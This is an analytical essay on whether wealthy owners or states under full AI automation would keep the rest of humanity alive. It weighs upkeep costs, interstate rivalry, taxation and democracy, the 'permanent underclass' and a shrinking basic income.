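Under rentism, owners live by charging for access to things that cost almost nothing to copy, such as software or the design of a drug. In an interview with Karlin in *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, Frase says this works only if there can be almost unlimited amounts of everything. If a decent life for the masses would mean a lower standard of living for the elite, he expects the rich to wall themselves off with drones and surveillance while everyone else dies. His term for this, exterminism, covers deaths from both genocide and "malign neglect".

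Scarcity explains why the rich might stop feeding people, but not why they would kill them. Frase's explanation is that once the ruling class no longer lives off workers, the poor are "merely a danger and an inconvenience" (quoted in Szetela's 2020 review of the book). An elite could also fear the poor in a world of plenty, but it could then afford to keep them content, so it would have a much stronger reason to kill them if supporting them were expensive.

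Some people expect the rich to keep everyone else alive as customers, but owners would not profit from this under full automation. An owner who paid $100 in tax and got it back in sales would have given away $100 worth of goods. The argument works today because a firm's customers earn their money by producing something. A better reason is that powerful people like having others to command. The New Statesman quotes Frase's remark that for many of them, power over others is "its own reward". This would not protect everyone, because no elite needs billions of servants.

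### The cost of upkeep

Keeping 8.2 billion people alive at $1,000 a year each would cost $8.2 trillion. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2026 at about $126 trillion. The table shows the share of output needed to support everyone at that standard and at a more comfortable one, if the population and prices stayed the same.

| Upkeep per person | Output now | Tenfold output | Thousandfold output |
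|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a year | 6.5% | 0.65% | 0.0065% |
| $10,000 a year | 65% | 6.5% | 0.065% |

A thousand dollars a year is a very low standard. It can keep someone alive where food and housing are cheap, but not in London.

How soon the cost of supporting people would become trivial depends on economic growth. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* defines "explosive" growth as more than 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, output grows tenfold in about nine years and a thousandfold in 26. At 3.1 per cent, the IMF's forecast for 2026, the same increases take 75 and 226 years.

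Money can also be a misleading measure, because the supply of land, energy and food may not grow as fast as everything else. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that anything in fixed supply, including land on Earth, would become much more valuable. If a quarter of each person's upkeep paid for land and rents rose in step with world output, upkeep at the lower standard would never fall below about 1.6 per cent of output, however rich the world became. Upkeep would take a larger share of output than it does now only if the price of what people need rose faster than output.

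That could happen if machines competed with people for land. A solar panel turns about a fifth of the sunlight it receives into electricity, while a field of wheat turns well under a hundredth into food. An owner who wanted more computing power might outbid every farmer in the district. But Tom Davidson notes in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If owners can build in space, they have much less reason to want farmland.

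The worldwide total also doesn't show who would pay. According to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026), growth is already very concentrated. A country with no AI industry, and nothing to sell to countries that have one, would depend on foreigners to support its people. After tenfold growth, basic upkeep for the whole world would cost 0.65 per cent of output. Since 1970 the United Nations has asked rich countries to give slightly more than that in aid, 0.7 per cent of national income, and most of them have never given that much. So even if upkeep became very cheap, it might still go unpaid.

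### Would rival states have to kill their people?

*Doom argument without ASI or misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that competition would force states to kill their own populations even if no leader wanted to. It starts from seven premises:

1. A country's power comes from its armed forces and its trade.
2. Both require labour and resources.
3. A country that kills its own people loses their labour.
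4. Most capital and supply chains now provide things for people, such as food, housing and health care.
5. AI will do most human work.
6. A country could switch the resources that support its people to weapons, industry and exports.
7. Countries compete, and one with a many-fold advantage can overrun the others.

In the past, killing its own people made a country weaker, but once machines do the work, it would free most of the economy for the pursuit of power. If even one country did this, the others would have to copy it or be overrun. They could stop it only by attacking a nuclear power based on a forecast, which the post considers unlikely.

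Armies and trade need labour and resources, and massacres destroy labour, but under full automation AI would, by assumption, do most of the work. Most of the economy now serves people, since households buy more than half of what the world produces, but that figure comes from an economy in which people produce most of the output and spend most of the income. An automated state that wanted more weapons could cut its people's consumption to bare upkeep without killing anyone. Killing them would then save only the cost of that upkeep.

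A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a state that reinvests all its output grows by 30 per cent a year, and one that spends a share u on upkeep grows by 30 × (1 − u) per cent. A rival that has killed its people and reinvests everything then pulls ahead each year by a factor of

1.3 / (1.3 − 0.3u).

| Share of output spent on upkeep | Years until the rival is twice as large | Years until it is ten times as large |
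|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,000 |
| 6.5% | 46 | 152 |
| 10% | 30 | 99 |
| 50% | 5.7 | 19 |

A state that spent half its output on its people would be in trouble within a decade or two, but one that spent 1 per cent could ignore the problem for centuries. If world output grew a thousandfold, 1 per cent of it would come to about $154,000 a year for each person alive today.

The table assumes that people's income rises with output. If the state pays them a fixed amount instead, it falls much less far behind its rival. If its output is Y and the fixed cost of upkeep is U, next year's output is Y + 0.3(Y − U). The surplus, Y − U, therefore grows by 30 per cent a year, as fast as the rival's economy. A state that starts by spending 6.5 per cent of its output on upkeep never falls more than 6.5 per cent behind.

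Killing the population would have to cost less than supporting it to be worthwhile, even to a government that cared only about power. Rohner cites an estimate that the average civil war reduces a country's GDP by about 15 per cent. Obedient machines might kill people with less damage to the economy, but the country could also lose its foreign trade.

These results depend on steady growth. Davidson considers a case that favours the rivalry argument more. If machines build more machines, growth may speed up as an economy gets bigger, though he notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much. If two isolated countries grow this way and one starts 5 per cent larger, his essay's equation implies that it will be one and a half times the other's size when it has grown tenfold, and six times when it has grown a hundredfold. A small early saving on upkeep could then decide which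 country dominates.

But countries are not isolated. Davidson argues that the size of the trading bloc is what matters, so a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else on its own. Other countries might keep trading with each other but exclude a state that had murdered its population. Countries that are behind can also copy the leader's technology, and Davidson thinks preventing this would take a large, coordinated effort. However, a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that even a small country with a head start of some years in AI could outgrow the rest, unless someone attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo.

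A state with a larger economy also cannot necessarily conquer one with a smaller economy. North Korea's economy is about a thousandth the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. A commenter on the original post made this point and added that it gives every country without nuclear weapons a reason to acquire them. AI might eventually weaken this deterrent by helping the stronger side find submarines and shoot down missiles.

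The argument also assumes that a state wants only power. Rulers and the officers and engineers they rely on would want their families and friends spared, which would reduce the saving. Killing only a minority or a conquered population would avoid this problem but save even less.

So the rivalry argument is weak as a prediction that states will exterminate their own people, but better as a reason to expect them to be stingy. The same commenter thought that inertia alone made deliberate genocide unlikely, but agreed that states would come to see welfare as money they could be spending on autonomous weapons and supercomputers. The post's author replied that states could divert food and water to exports and other uses and let people starve, turning to drones or viruses only if they resisted. By the figures above, the pressure to cut welfare would be strongest early on, when machines had taken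 most jobs but the economy had not yet grown much.

### Would a few generous owners be enough?

The most hopeful argument does not depend on people having votes or leverage. AI may create enormous wealth, at least some of its owners will care a little about others, and keeping everyone alive would cost them very little. If world income grew a thousandfold, owners who together received one-thousandth of it would have as much income as the whole world has now. They could keep everyone alive, at $1,000 per person a year, with 6.5 per cent of that income.

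Pessimists in online debates about AI reply that power over outsiders makes people callous. They cite slavery and colonial rule, when Europeans found moral reasons for whatever was profitable, and expect a larger gap in power to make people more callous. Others accept that some owners will be kind but doubt they will own much, because the contest to control AI may reward people who will do anything to win.

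Both sides could cite the Scottish Highlands in the 1840s, where some landlords sent food to hungry tenants and others shipped them to Canada. The tenants survived partly because they did not depend on any single landlord. If one owner in a thousand is generous, and people can receive help from anyone, that owner's gifts may be enough to keep them alive. But aid doesn't help people if their ruler blocks it, as militias blocked relief trains in Sudan.

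A company can also change its promise to share wealth before it has much to share. OpenAI originally limited its investors' profits to at most 100 times their investment, with everything above that going to a nonprofit. Alexander called this about as socially responsible as an AI company could get, and criticised the plan to change it. In October 2025 the company replaced the profit cap with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of them. That stake could still pay for a lot of upkeep, but the original terms would have given the nonprofit nearly all of an extreme profit.

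### Votes, taxes and property

Adam Smith wrote that we expect our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. *The benevolence of the butcher*, another LessWrong post, argues that AI would leave us relying on benevolence alone. It imagines that about 10,000 people own all the AI and robots, and could trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Strikes and revolts would be useless against them. The post gives this as a reason to doubt a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to tax capital and use the revenue to pay everyone an income.

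In one reply, someone who appears to be the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that states collect taxes through the threat of force rather than by relying on benevolence, and that in a democracy the voters keep formal control of the state. He accepts that labour will eventually have no real economic value, but denies that its value is the main thing holding American democracy together. He also argues that a democracy whose people did no useful work would be more stable than past monarchies, because it would have fewer plausible rival claimants to power and a better way of settling who governs next.

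Capitalists depend on formal rules too. Nearly everything they own is a legal title, which has value only while police and courts enforce it. If machines reliably follow whoever has legal authority over them, those machines strengthen the government's power to tax at least as much as the owner's claim to his property.

The original post answers that institutions might survive for a while out of inertia, until people in power noticed what they could get away with. It argues that kings kept their thrones only while feudal society had a use for them. The worry is reasonable, but inertia can last a long time. Britain's monarchs lost most of their power centuries ago, and the state still pays for their upkeep.

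Christiano's apparent reply lists several things that would have to change. Taxes on capital gains are inefficient and raise little money, and governments seem unlikely to reform them until they have no choice. In rich countries, income tax and social security contributions, which come mostly from wages, raise about half of all tax revenue. A government could lose that money just as millions of newly unemployed people applied for help. Armies would also need checks to ensure that machines nominally working for the voters actually do. *The benevolence of the butcher* suggests giving every citizen a piece of the cryptographic key that authorises orders to AI systems, so that a large group could block an order by acting together. It admits that nobody knows how to do this without also letting a single person paralyse the country.

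Alexander thinks it "pretty likely" that governments will keep control and that voters will tax the owners. People who now oppose wealth taxes because they think capitalism drives growth may feel differently once the plutocrats are immortal and no longer work. He also suggests that governments ask AI companies to instruct their models to obey the government over the company when the two conflict. This would help voters only while they controlled the government, and Drago and Laine's comparison with oil states is a reason to doubt that they would keep that control.

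Another weakness of the scenario of 10,000 owners who ignore everyone else is that the people they ignore could keep working for one another, as they do now. They would be poor compared with the owners but would not starve unless somebody also took their land, energy and raw materials. According to the reply, unless the owners seized the world's natural resources, the rest of humanity would eventually build its own AI.

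### The "permanent underclass"

Many people who work in AI now worry about a "permanent underclass" of people who have no capital when machines take over all work and so can never earn any. As Alexander explains the reasoning, if AI does even the work of founding companies, nobody can rise by having a good idea. If everyone has equally good AI advice on investing, all fortunes grow at the same rate, and people's relative wealth stays as it was when human work lost its value.

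He doubts it would be so simple. Suppose everyone receives $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in a year, as he imagines they might at the start. Someone who saves half would have $25 million a year later. At a return of 30 per cent, the same savings would take 26 years to reach that amount. In both cases, a person who began with a billion dollars would still be far ahead, but the saver would not be destitute. The example only works if people receive more than they need to live on and landlords don't raise rents to absorb the extra income.

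It is also doubtful that today's owners would keep their position. Wealth offers little protection against someone who controls the armed forces, and it gives that person a reason to attack its owner. When Sulla took power in Rome in 82 BC, he published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill, and seized their property. In 2003 Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man. He spent ten years in prison, and the state broke up his oil company. If a small group gained control of automated weapons, rich rivals would be a greater threat to it than poor people, and it might act against them first.

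Owners would also have to fear one another. In Forethought's essay, Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. 51 of them agree to trade only among themselves, and they outgrow the other 49. Nothing then stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who sees this coming has a reason to oppose the first step. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology, binding agreements or a strong government could still hold the first group together.

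If this is right, rich people have a selfish interest in preserving courts and elections, which protect their property as well as other people's pensions. But an unstable order isn't necessarily safer for the poor. A ruler who has just defeated his rivals may be frightened of everyone, and he could easily take over their machines.

### Support that shrinks slowly

Some pessimists expect that neglect and repression would leave few people outside the elite after several decades, without anyone deciding to kill them or stop paying them. In this scenario, a government introduces a basic income but later prefers to spend some of the money elsewhere, so the payment buys a little less each year. People with little hope for the future have fewer children, and when crowds protest, the government responds with force and calls them ungrateful.

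If payments rise by two percentage points a year less than the cost of living, they lose half their value in about 35 years. Something similar happened to American welfare between 1970 and 1996, when the typical state's cash payment to a poor family lost roughly half its purchasing power, mainly because legislators did not raise it in line with prices. Food stamps made up part of the loss.

American old-age pensions, by contrast, have risen automatically with prices since 1975, and politicians of both parties have been afraid to cut them. Pensioners are numerous, they vote, and nearly everyone expects to become one. Unemployed people in an automated democracy would be more like pensioners than like poor families in the 1980s, because they would be most of the electorate. Their payments would probably be safest if the law tied them to the output of the machines, so that a government would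 have to cut them openly instead of letting inflation erode their value.

Birth rates can fall a long way without any government plan to lower them. South Korea's fertility rate was 0.75 children per woman in 2024, which would make each generation little more than a third the size of the last, and the government has spent heavily trying to raise it. Under full automation, a government might welcome such a decline, since every child would be another person to support. A shrinking population would also give it less reason to exclude or kill people.

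But a guaranteed income could give the state a reason to control births directly. Alexander points out that somebody would have to limit how many children people had if each child came with a claim on public money, especially once technology allowed a person to have thousands. Almost nobody would mind a limit in the thousands, but many would mind a limit of one. China imposed a one-child limit on most urban families for 35 years, and officials forced many women to have abortions or be sterilised, even though the government still expected children to grow up and work.
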